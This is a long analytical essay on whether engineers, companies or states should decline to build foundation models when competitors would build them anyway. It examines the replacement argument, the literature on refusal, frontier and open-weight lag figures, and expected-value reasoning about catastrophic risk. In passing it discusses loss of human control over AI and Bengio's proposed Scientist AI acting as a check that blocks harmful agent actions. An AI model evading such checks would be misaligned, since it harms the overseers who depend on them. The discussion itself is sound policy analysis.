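# Whether to refuse to build foundation models when competitors will build them anyway

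## The choice not to build, and the standard reply to it

A foundation model is a large AI model trained on broad data and adaptable to many uses, such as the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. A handful of companies compete closely to build the most capable ones, at great expense, and some of the people who work on them believe the models could do serious harm. Those people could refuse to build them. The usual reply is that refusing would achieve nothing, because a competitor would build the same model anyway, perhaps with less care. Whether that reply is right matters both to an engineer weighing a job offer and to a government considering whether to slow its own industry.

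### What the term covers

*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (Bommasani, Hudson et al., 2021), written by more than a hundred researchers at Stanford University, introduced the term "foundation model" and defined it by how such a model is made and what people can then do with it. In pretraining, the first and most expensive stage, the model learns from vast amounts of data, mostly through exercises that need no human labelling, such as guessing the missing word in a sentence. A developer then adapts the model to particular jobs, for instance by training it further on a narrower set of examples. The researchers chose the word "foundation" to convey that the model is unfinished by itself and that a great deal will depend on it.

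The decision to build a foundation model is unusual because the model's flaws tend to pass to every product built on it, and because its makers do not fully know, when they start, what it will be able to do. OpenAI's GPT-3, the leading example in 2021, could perform new tasks from a written description alone, an ability its makers had neither trained for nor foreseen. Deciding whether to pretrain another one means reasoning about the effects of a model that could end up in any number of systems nobody has thought of yet, which Bommasani and colleagues concede is harder than reasoning about the effects of a particular system on particular users.

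### The points at which someone can decline

Bommasani and colleagues distinguished research on foundation models, which produces papers and demonstrations, from deployment, which puts the models into people's lives. A developer could do the research without deploying the models. By 2026 a finer division is more useful, since someone can stop at any of at least six points.

1. A line of research. A scientist can leave a method alone, or work on making models cheaper to run or easier to understand instead of larger.
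2. Pretraining. If the developer stops here, the model never exists.
3. Internal use. A company can finish a model and hold off from using it in its own work. This has come to matter because models now help to build their successors. In December 2026 Jared Kaplan, the chief science officer of Anthropic, proposed a delay before a company puts a new frontier model to that use, according to the Chinese news site IT之家, in *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*.
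4. Public release. This usually means access through the company's own website or programming interface, where the company can watch what people do and cut them off. It can also be partial. The payments company Block offered early access to its speech model Dessa only to a small group of AI safety researchers, as PYMNTS reported in *Google Tops AI Smarts Ranking as OpenAI Slashes Prices*.
5. Publication of the weights. The weights are the numbers that a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run and modify the model without the developer's leave. Release and publication are separate choices: Moonshot AI, a Beijing company, launched its Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October 2026 and planned to make it free to download only in early November, according to PYMNTS. A developer can withdraw a service, but it cannot call back files that strangers have already copied.
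6. Sale to a particular customer. OpenAI restricted GPT-6 Cyber, a model that had found 81 previously unknown high-severity flaws in the Firefox browser, to security customers it had approved, as PYMNTS noted in *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*.

Refusal here means deciding, for a reason, not to do one of these things when one could have done it. How much a refusal rules out depends heavily on which of them is refused. A company that pretrains a model but refuses to put it on the market must still guard it against thieves and against misuse by its own staff.

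Employees, teams, companies and states can all decline to build, but each declines something different. An employee can turn down an assignment or resign, and in most cases the project continues with a replacement. If a team declines together, the company may lose skills it cannot quickly replace. A company can cancel the training run. A state can decline on behalf of its own laboratories and, unlike an engineer or a company, can also forbid others to build, at least as far as its laws and its influence over the chip supply extend.

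### The Stanford argument

Bommasani and colleagues posed the question in nearly its current form in section 5.6.5 of the Stanford report, "When not to build", which takes up little more than one of the report's roughly 160 pages. They write that the development of powerful technologies is "not like gravity", which acts on people from outside. Technologies result from human choices, so technologists can choose not to build, design or deploy a foundation model. They add that the choice need not be all or nothing, since a researcher can work in a field while challenging its assumptions or steering research towards other ends. Asking when not to build also leads to the wider question of what conditions a model should meet before anyone builds it.

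They discuss the grounds for declining only briefly, borrowing two principles from the Belmont Report, a 1979 American statement on the ethics of research with human subjects. Beneficence gives a reason to reconsider a project that might do more harm than good, or no good at all. Respect for persons means that a community may keep an existing way of doing things, even a less efficient one, because it values the human contact. Most of the cases they have in mind are products adapted from a foundation model, or avenues of research. They do not give an example of the harder case, a foundation model that nobody should have pretrained.

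They observe that when a person, team or company decides not to build, the decision invites the reply that "if we don't build this, someone else will", and will probably do it worse. They object first that comparing the harm done by the two models leaves out integrity. They take this idea from the philosopher Bernard Williams, and it means that people care whether the bad model is their own work or somebody else's. They also object that if even one company builds the most effective version of an ethically dubious model, it makes it easier for others to do the same and puts those that stay out at a competitive disadvantage. Whether "someone else" will build therefore depends partly on what each company chooses to do.

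They conclude from this that the question is as much collective as individual, and that the profession needs codes its members actually follow. They found the field badly equipped for this. Medicine has the Hippocratic oath, American law requires a regulator to approve new drugs before they are sold, and ethics boards review research on human subjects. AI had professional bodies with ethics statements, but no oath or review procedure that both industry and universities generally accepted.

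Bommasani and colleagues outline the problem well, but their argument is thin because they support each objection only with a citation. They do not say how much integrity should weigh when the difference in outcomes is large, or how a professional code would restrain a company whose staff had not adopted it.

### Two questions in one reply

People who give the reply usually run together two questions: what ought I to do, and what would my doing it change? Written out in full, the argument seems to go like this:

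Premise 1: If we do not build this model, someone else will build one much like it.

Premise 2: Their model will be no safer than ours.

Interim conclusion: Our declining would prevent no harm.

Premise 3: The only reason we could have for declining is the harm it would prevent.

Conclusion: We have no reason to decline.

This is the replacement argument. Everything down to the interim conclusion is a forecast of the counterfactual effect of building, which is the difference between what happens if one builds and what would have happened otherwise. Evidence about rivals' money, chips and release dates can support or weaken that forecast. Premise 3 is an ethical claim that people seldom state when they give the reply, and no fact about competitors could establish it.

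There are two separate ways to resist the argument. An engineer may grant that the model will be built regardless and still think it wrong to be the one who builds it, much as an accountant may refuse to falsify books even if a colleague would do it willingly. Or a company may accept that only consequences count but dispute the forecast, perhaps because its rivals would need another year, or would feel less pressure to build if it dropped out. Bommasani and colleagues do a little of each. Their appeal to integrity answers Premise 3, and their point about opening the door to other companies casts doubt on Premise 1.

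The further claim that others would do it worse also changes the conclusion. If a less careful developer would otherwise build the model, then building it does some good by comparison, and the argument becomes a positive reason to build rather than just an excuse. People often move from the excuse to the reason without acknowledging the change, although the stronger conclusion requires evidence about how the rival would behave, in addition to evidence that a rival exists.

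The Stanford report is not consistent on this point. Shortly before "When not to build", in a discussion of whether to release models, Bommasani and colleagues consider well-resourced groups that might use a model for large-scale disinformation or cyberwarfare. They argue that such groups could probably make a similar model if nobody released one, so the harm they might do should not weigh heavily in the decision. That leaves the harm from people who could misuse a model but could not create one, such as spammers and students who cheat, and they judge that the benefits of release outweigh it. Their claim that well-resourced groups could make their own model is the forecasting half of the replacement argument, and it largely decides the question of release for them. Perhaps one can accept that reasoning about release and object to it about building. But they do not explain the difference,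 and if it matters who builds a bad model, it would seem to matter who releases it.

The forecast that someone else will step in also depends on the stage at which a company declines. If it turns away a customer, that customer may find another supplier the same afternoon, but if a leading company decides not to pretrain its next model, only a few others could make an equivalent, and they would need time. "Someone else will" doesn't specify when, which matters for many purposes.

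### The competitors in December 2026

Three American companies lead the field: Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Meta and several Chinese laboratories, including Moonshot AI, Z.ai and DeepSeek, follow them. The lead changes hands among the first three within weeks. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, announced on 28 October, took first place on the independent Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index with 59 points. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, which went on to pass it with 65, was out by 11 November, when Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported that it had set a record on a different index. The blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, pointed out that Fable 5.2 leads only at its maximum setting and ties with its rivals at 62 one step below. The gap in time can be roughly measured from Google's Gemini 4 Argon, which came out about six weeks after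 Claude Fable 5.1 and which Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, scored level with it. The best models with published weights are further behind. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured each one's lag from the first day a publicly available closed model had reached its score. On 3 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind by this count, and Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind. The gap is greater in cybersecurity, where Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, published by the research group Epoch AI on 16 October, found that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind the closed leaders.

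These figures change over time. Kimi K3.1 Pro was only 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November, and the lag grew each day that no better open model appeared. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives an average lag of four months for the first part of 2026. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK's AI Security Institute measured a cybersecurity gap of four to seven months with somewhat older models, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. Tom's Hardware, in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reported an estimate that the Chinese lag could grow to nine months as the United States restricts access to chips and American companies make their models harder to copy. Raschka also cautions that the companies may have reached a given score earlier with models they kept private, which would make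 the real lag longer than the public one.

A more basic problem with using such numbers to support the reply is that they measure how long a laboratory takes to catch up when it has a leader to follow. Tom's Hardware describes a widespread belief that Chinese laboratories owe much of their progress to distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, though several of the laboratories deny it. To the extent that the belief is true, a laboratory three months behind Anthropic might need much longer than three months to reach the same point if Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had all chosen not to build models that capable. Premise 1 depends on how long it would take without those leaders, which benchmark comparisons don't measure.

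When the competitors are states, the reply depends on the size of the lead. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has argued that the American lead limits how far democracies can slow down, because if they slow more than that, projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party will overtake them. Qian quotes this argument in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* and describes asking people in Washington how large a lead would be enough. Nobody had a clear answer. Judging by the policies on offer, Qian thinks the implicit answer is that a larger lead is always better, and on that view no lead would ever be large enough to permit a slowdown.

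## How refusing differs from doing nothing

People reply that someone else will build it only when a person or company has declined to build something, which happens less often than it seems. Developers never make most of the models they could, usually because they lack the money or chips, an early version performs badly, or nobody thinks of the idea. None of these is refusal, though each can look like it from outside.

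### A definition

Not building a foundation model counts as refusal when four conditions hold. The person or organisation was able to build it, considered building it and decided against it, had a reason that counts against the model itself, and is ready to state that reason to people with a fair claim to ask.

The condition about reasons needs to be stricter, because companies always have some reason for cancelling a project. A rough test is whether the reason would still count against a project that was certain to make a profit. The concern that a project would help people make weapons passes this test, even if cancelling also saves money, but the concern that it would lose money does not.

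These conditions make most cases easy to sort. A start-up without the chips to pretrain a large model is unable to build one, so it cannot refuse to. A laboratory that has never thought about cloning voices is indifferent to it rather than refusing to do it. A company that drops a product because customers didn't want it has made a commercial decision.

Delay is harder to classify. In February 2019 OpenAI released only a reduced version of GPT-2, an early language model, and it released the full version eight months later. Bommasani and colleagues recount that OpenAI hoped to use the time to test for bias and prepare for misuse. OpenAI was postponing the full model's release more than refusing it. A delay comes closer to refusal when the developer sets a condition for release and would withhold the model for as long as that condition is unmet.

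Redirecting effort also differs from refusing, because a team may move to a more promising project without seeing anything wrong with the old one. People who refuse usually do redirect their effort, but the move by itself is not evidence of a refusal.

Bommasani and colleagues write that inviting people to consider refusing is not the same as telling them "Do nothing". They ask for a deliberate choice about what deserves the time, money, expertise and energy that a model consumes. Sometimes new policy or more funding would address a problem better than a model would. They also want people to be able to opt out at many stages, including people who never build anything. Those whose data trains a model should be able to withhold it, and to withdraw consent they gave before anyone had thought of the present use.

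Their claim that refusal need not be all or nothing is true but easy to abuse. If challenging assumptions inside a laboratory counts as refusal, then nearly everyone who has raised a complaint in a meeting has refused. The claim is harder to abuse when it specifies what the person refuses to do. For example, an engineer who works on interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model, may refuse to work on pretraining but is still helping a company that pretrains models.

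### Where the idea comes from

The literature behind the Stanford passage began in ethnography. In *On Ethnographic Refusal*, Simpson (2007) wrote about her own community, the Mohawks of Kahnawake in southern Quebec. For over a century Canadian law had taken Indian status away from women who married outsiders, and when the law changed, the community argued bitterly over who belonged. A man excluded by the membership rules kept telling Simpson in an interview that "no one seems to know" about these matters, although everyone knew and talked about them all the time. Simpson took this as a refusal, so she stopped pressing him and left the details out of her article.

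She would not publish what would hurt people or weaken the control the community's scholars had won over how it was portrayed. In her account, people who refuse are exercising authority over what outsiders get to know about them. Tuck and Yang (2014), in *R Words*, built on her work and argued that refusal both restricts research and exposes how research already limits the people it studies and takes from them.

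Benjamin (2016), in *Informed Refusal*, applied the idea to medicine. Doctors routinely ask patients for informed consent, and she examined what it means to refuse. Sethe Hart, who was bringing up a granddaughter with sickle cell disease, refused every study the clinic proposed. Leaders of the San people of southern Africa objected to a 2010 genome study because the researchers had bypassed the San councils, although each participant had agreed to take part. In the third case, British officials proposed genetic ancestry tests for asylum seekers. Refusing could lead to deportation, so other people had to object on the asylum seekers' behalf.

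Benjamin draws two lessons that also apply to builders. A person can refuse only what someone has offered, which restates the ability condition. An informed refusal also includes some idea of what should exist instead. For example, after the San leaders objected, South African researchers and lawyers held workshops with the councils on how genome projects should consult people and share the benefits.

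Refusal works differently for engineers than for patients, however. Hart's refusal is enough to keep her granddaughter out of the study even if another family enrols, so it would make no sense to tell her that someone else will do it anyway. A developer who refuses to train a model has no guarantee that the model won't exist. Hart was also resisting people with more authority than she had, whereas a frontier developer is usually the more powerful party. The literature on research subjects is useful for explaining what a refusal is, but it isn't evidence that refusing to build does any good.

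Designers had meanwhile come at the question from their own side. Baumer and Silberman, in *When the Implication Is Not to Design (Technology)*, which appeared in 2011, complained that researchers on human-computer interaction rarely concluded that a technology was simply out of place. They proposed three questions:

- Would a low-tech approach, or one with no technology at all, do equally well?
- Might the technology cause more harm than the situation it addresses?
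- Does it solve a version of the problem that suits a computer, and leave the real problem alone?

Baumer and Silberman discuss a suggestion to put temperature sensors in a garden to decide where to plant tomatoes, and point out that one could ask the neighbours instead. They also describe a team that designed a handheld device for taking notes in church, which worshippers feared would disturb their "inner stillness". Baumer and Silberman wanted researchers to treat findings like this as results, and to publish their reasons for abandoning a design along with the design they chose. They weren't against technology, and one of their recommendations is headed "Don't Stop Building".

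In August 2019, ten scholars at a University of Michigan workshop began work on the Feminist Data Manifest-No, which consists of ten refusals, each paired with a commitment. For instance, they refuse the use of data about people in perpetuity and commit to retiring data that no longer serves the people it describes. In Manifest-No's *Why refusal*, the scholars credit Simpson and Tuck, among others, with this idea of refusal as a "no" that is also a "yes". Their tenth commitment is to enter ethically compromised places, including industry, to subvert them and open them up. Someone could therefore sign the declaration and then join a frontier developer. By the four conditions above, that person has not refused the job, though they might well refuse particular work once inside.

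In her 2021 essay "Stop Building Bad AI", the political philosopher Annette Zimmermann argued that justice demands attention to purpose above profit or performance, according to the summary in Boston Review's *Redesigning AI*. In a later interview, *The algorithmic is political* (2024), she questioned the common assumption that continuing to deploy AI tools and gradually improving them will eventually benefit everyone. She thinks one should first ask whether AI belongs in a given domain at all. In Princeton Engineering's *When It's Best to Let A.I. Go Unused* (2021), she also argued that it may be better to leave some tools unused after someone has built them. If Zimmermann is right, making a system more accurate does not improve it when nobody should be pursuing its purpose.

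All this advice works best for products with a specific use. A designer can compare a garden sensor with a conversation over the fence, but a foundation model has no single use, so there is no particular alternative to compare it with. Its developer still has purposes, such as selling software that replaces office work, and one can ask Zimmermann's question about those.

### Why organisations abandon AI projects

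Much of this literature treats ethics as the main reason for not building. Chappidi and Singh (2026), in *To Build or Not to Build?*, checked that against what organisations do. They sorted the causes of abandonment described in about 160 academic papers, news stories and industry reports into six categories, then looked for real cases in two places.

The first was a public repository of AI incidents and controversies, which held 2,109 entries in October 2025. A keyword search on how the organisation had responded produced 143 candidates. Chappidi and Singh excluded 52, mostly because the system wasn't really AI or had come back after a pause, and kept 91. The second was an anonymous survey of practitioners recruited through professional networks. It produced 28 usable responses, describing 12 abandoned projects and five that the respondent thought the organisation should have abandoned but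 didn't. A single case could involve several factors.

| Factor | Public incidents (91) | Survey cases (17) |
|---|---|---|
| Ethical concerns | 81 | 3 |
| Feedback or protest from those affected | 45 | 8 |
| Legal or regulatory concerns | 37 | 1 |
| Technical difficulties in development | 23 | 14 |
| Organisational problems | 10 | 9 |
| Shortage of money, time or skills | 4 | 9 |

(Their text gives slightly different counts for some of the public incidents, but the pattern is the same.)

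Chappidi and Singh conclude that organisations often abandon AI for reasons that have little to do with ethics, and their support comes mainly from the survey. The two columns differ largely because of where the cases come from. People file a report in an incident repository when a system has caused trouble, and 77 of the 91 systems were already in use when the organisation abandoned them. The survey covered projects at an earlier stage, before anyone outside had heard of them. Ethical concerns played a part in three of its 12 abandoned projects, and all three also had technical difficulties.

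The survey covers only seventeen cases, and the people who answered it may not be typical. None of the projects were frontier models; they included a chatbot for people applying for public assistance and a tool to identify fraudulent cryptocurrency users. Still, the survey is consistent with the unsurprising view that ethical objections mostly gain force after release, when protesters or regulators back them, while projects that end early do so because they didn't work or cost too much. Most respondents knew of no procedure for deciding whether to build. If that is common, many organisations never get to a point where they could refuse.

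### Hard cases

One respondent described an organisation that had hoped to compete with the industry by building its own language model. It gave up at the evaluation stage because it was short of computing power and data and found it easier to buy from someone else. If the organisation now said it had stayed out of the AI race on principle, that would be false, since the respondent reported no ethical concerns and it is doubtful that the organisation could have built a competitive model.

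Outsiders seldom have a questionnaire to consult, but they can look for a reason stated before the money ran out and see whether the project resumes when funding returns. Several respondents expected their organisations to revive the abandoned project if they had "more time" or more staff, as one would expect after a commercial cancellation. A refusal should hold even if the budget improves. Similar checks are worth making on much bigger cases, such as OpenAI's cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra.

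A refusal can also look like a commercial decision. When ethical arguments alone might not persuade an organisation, Chappidi and Singh recommend stressing the cost of lawsuits and protests. An engineer who follows this advice may get a dangerous project stopped, but the reason recorded in the minutes will be expense. Presumably, some cancellations that look commercial are refusals by at least one person involved, and surveys of the factors behind cancellations will tend to miss them.

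A silent refusal can also be hard to distinguish from doing nothing. Suppose a researcher thinks of a way to make models much better at designing pathogens, drops the idea and tells nobody. The researcher could have pursued the idea, had a good reason not to and decided against it. Being ready to state the reason doesn't require announcing it, so an honest answer to a direct question would be enough. But even that may be too strict, because a full explanation would describe the method. Simpson's interviewee had a similar problem and answered a direct question with "no one seems to know", because explaining himself would have revealed what he was withholding. It seems reasonable to ask only that refusers let the questioner understand that they are declining, as he did, and give as much of the reason as they safely can.

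Still, if a researcher stays silent, a colleague may develop the same method next month without learning that someone objected to it. Baumer and Silberman ask designers to publish their reasons for abandoning a design. This makes more sense for garden sensors than for pathogens, but it seems right for most work in between.

A researcher can also leave one kind of AI to build another. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, founded the non-profit LawZero in 2025, and in October 2026 he urged safety-minded staff to quit the frontier companies. LawZero is working on what Bengio calls Scientist AI, a system without goals of its own that would explain observations and estimate how likely statements are to be true. Most frontier developers are building agents, which pursue goals and take actions. Bengio hopes that a Scientist AI could help with research and also act as a check on agents, blocking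 any proposed action that it estimates is too likely to do harm.

Bengio was at a university rather than a frontier company, but he could surely have joined one. His reasons are public, and they concern what agents might do. By the four conditions, he has refused to build powerful AI agents, though not powerful AI in general. How much his refusal rules out depends on whether the design works as intended. A user might turn a very good predictor into something close to an agent by repeatedly asking it which action would best achieve a goal. And if companies adopt Scientist AI as a guardrail, LawZero will make it easier to sell the agents that Bengio won't build. Neither point seems decisive against LawZero, and Bengio's refusal at least comes with a proposal.

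Timnit Gebru, the founder of the Distributed AI Research Institute, also wants to combine refusal with building, though her worries are quite different. In an interview for the podcast Reimagining, she discussed how to build just and useful machine learning tools while saying no to harmful AI.

### Who can afford to refuse, and who takes over

Several of these writers concede that refusal is easier for people in secure positions. Benjamin calls it an "at times privileged" first step that not everyone can take, and the Manifest-No acknowledges that some people cannot opt out without coming to further harm. An AI engineer with savings and other job offers can quit immediately, but one whose visa depends on the job may have to keep quiet.

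This is a good objection to blaming people who don't refuse, but a much weaker one to refusal itself, because the people with most influence over whether a frontier model goes ahead are generally among the more secure. Benjamin proposes building refusal into institutions, so that it doesn't depend on vulnerable individuals standing up to authority. Architects have tried something similar. Since 2020 the American Institute of Architects has barred its members from designing execution chambers or cells for long-term solitary confinement. The rule followed a campaign that began in 2003, as Prospect's *Want to stop harmful tech?* (2023) recounts. A junior architect who gets such an assignment can now point to the rule instead of arguing from conscience alone.

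The other objection is that the ban covers only members, so if humane architects won't design these cells, less humane ones presumably will, and the cells may be worse. Prospect counters this with the experience of Chelsea Barabas, a doctoral student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Her team wanted to improve the algorithms that advise courts on whether to release defendants before trial. After talking to community organisers, Barabas came to believe that even a better algorithm would make the team complicit in how society treats people in custody. The team modelled the judges instead, producing a tool that estimated the risk that a judge would unlawfully deprive someone of liberty.

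Someone else may have improved the algorithm for defendants, and Prospect's account doesn't rule that out. But the objection covers only the project that the refusers gave up. A fair comparison also includes what they did with their time, which in this case was to produce a tool that would probably not otherwise have existed. It is less clear how much this helps a frontier developer. A small research team can change its subject in a few weeks, but a company with billions of dollars in chips and investors expecting a return would need a far larger alternative that was also profitable.

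## What would justify not building a model

A company with no competitors would still need a good reason not to build a model. If it had none even when declining meant the model would never exist, there would be little point in arguing about rivals. People have proposed five reasons: the model would do more harm than good, the people it endangers have not agreed to the danger, something other than a model would solve the problem better, the model fails a safety standard fixed in advance, and the work serves the wrong people.

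### More harm than good

Bommasani and colleagues base the argument about harm on beneficence, one of the principles of the Belmont Report. In the original text (US Department of Health and Human Services, *Read the Belmont Report*), beneficence consists of two rules: do not harm, and maximise possible benefits while minimising possible harms. The commission that wrote the report told people who review experiments to consider how likely a harm is separately from how bad it would be, but admitted that they would rarely be able to put numbers on either.

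The commission also wrote that beneficence requires concern for the benefits people lose when research does not go ahead. The principle can therefore count against abandoning a model as well as against building one. A long list of possible harms isn't enough to justify refusing, because the developer has to compare them with the model's benefits.

It is unclear how far, if at all, the principle applies to AI. The Belmont Report covers experiments on particular human subjects, and in a footnote it declines to set any policy for "social experimentation" because the problems might be substantially different. Releasing a foundation model to the public looks more like a social experiment than like a drug trial, so the report offers AI developers a useful analogy rather than a rule that already applies to them.

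### People who were never asked

Medical researchers cannot justify an experiment by its results alone, because the subjects also have to consent. The Belmont Report bases this requirement on respect for persons and divides consent into three elements: subjects must receive adequate information, understand it, and be free to refuse.

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, has accused governments of letting companies "essentially play Russian roulette with every human being on earth", as Fortune (2026) reported from a summit in New Delhi. If Russell is right about the danger, the public, unlike people who choose to play Russian roulette, lacks all three elements of consent, because companies keep some of their models private, experts disagree about the risk, and people who would rather not take it cannot avoid it.

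Requiring consent is difficult because almost everything people do puts others at some risk. Drivers endanger pedestrians and power stations endanger their neighbours, and if every pedestrian and neighbour had a veto, nobody could drive or generate electricity. A workable version of the principle must allow some risks without individual consent, presumably when they are small, when the people who face them share the benefits, and when a legitimate authority has set a limit on their behalf.

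Aviation roughly meets those conditions, but AI mostly lacks the authority. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts' views, compares AI with aviation, medicines and nuclear power. In those industries too, the public is the most vulnerable party, while engineers, manufacturers and regulators have the main responsibility for prevention. Mandatory standards, enforcement and liability make up for this mismatch in those industries, but for AI they are new or missing.

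Part of the complaint about consent is a complaint about missing regulation, which may be why Russell directs it at governments. If an elected government licensed frontier models, that would only partly answer him, because an American regulator has no standing to accept a risk of death on behalf of people in India or Brazil.

### A better remedy

The Belmont Report asks researchers to determine whether they need human subjects at all, and to reduce the risks to those the research requires. A developer can similarly ask whether people could get the benefit without the model. The alternative to a single product might be a new policy or a larger budget, but the realistic alternative to a foundation model is usually an older or smaller one.

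A developer deciding whether to build a new model may count only the benefits and harms it would add to those of existing models. This excludes many of the benefits that people attribute to AI. For example, if a hospital can draft its letters with an existing model, that use is no reason to train a new one. Likewise, fraud that existing models make easy is not much of a reason to refuse to build another.

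### A standard fixed in advance

Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes that American law treat frontier models somewhat like aircraft. Qualified outsiders would test every model above a certain amount of computing power for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of human control, and automated AI research that could speed up the other three. The government could then block a model that posed unacceptable risks. Several frontier developers have also written their own thresholds.

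A company that has just spent heavily on training will be tempted to find the test results reassuring. That is harder to do if it wrote down beforehand what would count as failure. With a fixed test, people who disagree about how dangerous a model is can also agree on what they would do if it failed.

But somebody has to train a model before anyone can test it, so a failed test can justify keeping a finished model off the market, and perhaps out of use inside the company, but it comes too late to justify not pretraining it. Russell wants a condition that applies earlier. He said on a World Economic Forum podcast that companies should not build AI as intelligent as humans unless they already have a way to keep control of it. No developer has a method that would satisfy him, so for now his condition rules out building such AI.

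### Work for the wrong people

Some people object to a technology more because of whom it will help when it works than because it might go wrong. Rogaway (2015), in *The Moral Character of Cryptographic Work*, made this argument to other cryptographers after Edward Snowden revealed the extent of American mass surveillance. He wrote that cryptography "rearranges power" because it affects who can do what. Most of his colleagues thought of their field as a set of politically neutral puzzles, while ordinary people had hardly any privacy in their communications. He wanted cryptographers to consider whom a project would help or harm before taking it on, and to choose employers and funders the same way.

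Rogaway checked by hand who had funded the papers at CRYPTO, one of the main cryptography conferences. Among papers that acknowledged outside funding from American sources, fewer than 15% named the Department of Defense between 2000 and 2010, but 65% did between 2012 and 2015. He argued that research shifts towards its sponsors' aims, even when researchers believe it doesn't. The count doesn't show that the funding changed anyone's research, although he also recalls that the National Security Agency tried to block one of his grants in 1996.

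Rogaway concedes that it can be impossible to foresee whether a line of work will do good, but he still thinks scientists have to investigate and decide. He blames "technological optimism" that few do, because people who expect every innovation to turn out well in the end see no need to choose between them.

The Belmont Report's principle of justice supports him, though Bommasani and colleagues don't use it in "When not to build". Under that principle, researchers should not place the burdens of a study on people who are unlikely to share in its benefits. A model that replaces office workers might violate this principle. Amodei raises a different worry about power, that AI in the wrong hands could be the "ultimate tool of autocracy", partly because automated weapons might obey unlawful orders that trained humans would object to.

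A police state and the journalists investigating it could use the same model. Objections about whom a model would serve therefore seem to be more a reason to choose customers carefully than a reason not to pretrain it, unless the developer can tell in advance that its main customers will be ones it shouldn't serve.

### Uses nobody has thought of

All five grounds are easier to apply to a product than to a foundation model. The developer of a tool that ranks applicants for public housing, for example, knows who will use it and how officials rank applicants now, and can ask tenants what they think. A developer about to pretrain a foundation model doesn't have this information for most of the model's eventual uses. Whether a single application is a good or bad idea, be it ranking housing applicants or reading X-rays, doesn't settle whether anyone should train the base model.

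A developer could instead judge a model by its likely abilities rather than its uses. A model that is very good at writing software will probably also be good at finding security flaws, whatever its customers intend. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* gives another reason to look at the model itself. A single model can enable cyberattacks, disinformation and weapons development, so one safeguard on the model can reduce many risks at once. Refusing to pretrain is the most extreme such safeguard, and it eliminates the good uses along with the bad. Forecasts of abilities can also be wrong, as they were with GPT-3.

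Amodei relates the problem to the Collingridge dilemma, in which people often can't anticipate a technology's effects until it is too late to manage them easily. He writes that the risks were too unclear in 2023 and 2024 for good legislation, so Anthropic asked for transparency first and stricter rules later. Someone more cautious could conclude instead that if effects will be hard to manage by the time they are clear, a developer should go slowly before then.

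The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) is the main professional society for computer scientists. Its code of ethics (ACM, 2018) advises that if nobody can reliably predict a system's future risks, its makers should reassess them frequently as people use it, or not deploy it. Taken literally, this covers every foundation model. Because a company cannot recall published weights, the advice is a much stronger argument against publishing them than against selling access.

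In one of the ACM's fictional cases, a researcher called Quinn has built software that links genetic, medical and social media records, and wants to publish the code. The people in the records had agreed to the data collection but could not have anticipated the risk of linking their records this way. The ACM advises Quinn to return to the ethics board, whose members may not understand the technical danger, and to consider sharing the code only on request. Restricting access is sensible for a tool that already exists, but it is less help to someone deciding whether to create one.

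### A small chance of catastrophe

The harm and consent grounds for not building a model can lead to different conclusions, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a new model would speed up medical research enough to save 40 million lives that nothing else would save, but with probability *p* it would instead cause a catastrophe that kills all eight billion people alive. The expected number of deaths is 8 billion × *p*, and the expected number of lives saved is 40 million × (1 − *p*). The two are equal when *p* is about 0.5%.

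| Probability of catastrophe | Expected deaths | Expected lives saved | Verdict by counting lives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.8 million | 40 million | Build |
| 1 in 1,000 | 8 million | 40 million | Build |
| 1 in 100 | 80 million | 39.6 million | Do not build |
| 1 in 10 | 800 million | 36 million | Do not build |

Two people who agree about everything else could still reach opposite conclusions because one puts the risk at one in 1,000 and the other at one in 100. Nobody can measure the probability of an unprecedented event precisely enough to say which is right.

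The break-even point also depends on whether one counts the people who would never be born if humanity went extinct. Including 800 billion of them lowers the acceptable risk from one in 200 to about one in 20,000. A company also has reason to wait because it cannot undo a catastrophe but can still build the model later, after learning more about the risk.

The calculation so far assumes that it is acceptable to put some people at risk for other people's benefit. Someone who rejects that would also refuse to build at a risk of one in 1,000, and perhaps at one in 10,000. Both views appear in medical ethics. The nineteenth-century physiologist Claude Bernard held that a researcher should not injure one person, however much others would benefit. The Belmont commission accepted that benefits to others can sometimes justify a risk to the subject, if researchers have protected the subject's rights.

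A good reply to the strict view is that a person who knew only the average odds would accept a one-in-1,000 risk of catastrophe. Each person would face a 0.1% risk of dying in the catastrophe and have, on average, about a 0.5% chance of being saved by the model. But people know more than this about themselves, and a healthy ten-year-old has less to gain than a patient with an incurable disease. It also matters whether people have actually agreed, since favourable odds do not excuse a surgeon who operates on an unwilling patient.

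Experts mostly put the probability of catastrophe far above one in 200. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* puts the probability of a catastrophic outcome above 5% for each of the 24 AI risks it considers, even if companies and governments adopt cost-effective precautions. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) reports that Amodei has put the chance of something going catastrophically wrong "on the scale of human civilization" at 10% to 25%. It also cites a 2023 survey in which 38% of researchers gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome if AI came to outperform people at everything.

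According to the table, anyone who believes such numbers should not build. However, the numbers apply to the development of AI as a whole rather than to the next model, and a catastrophe might not kill everyone. The people who give these numbers also tend to expect benefits much larger than saving 40 million lives.

### What people lose if nobody builds

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argues for accepting high risks to develop superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds human abilities. He compares developing it to risky surgery on a patient who will otherwise die, because everyone now alive will die without some large advance in medicine, and superintelligence might provide it.

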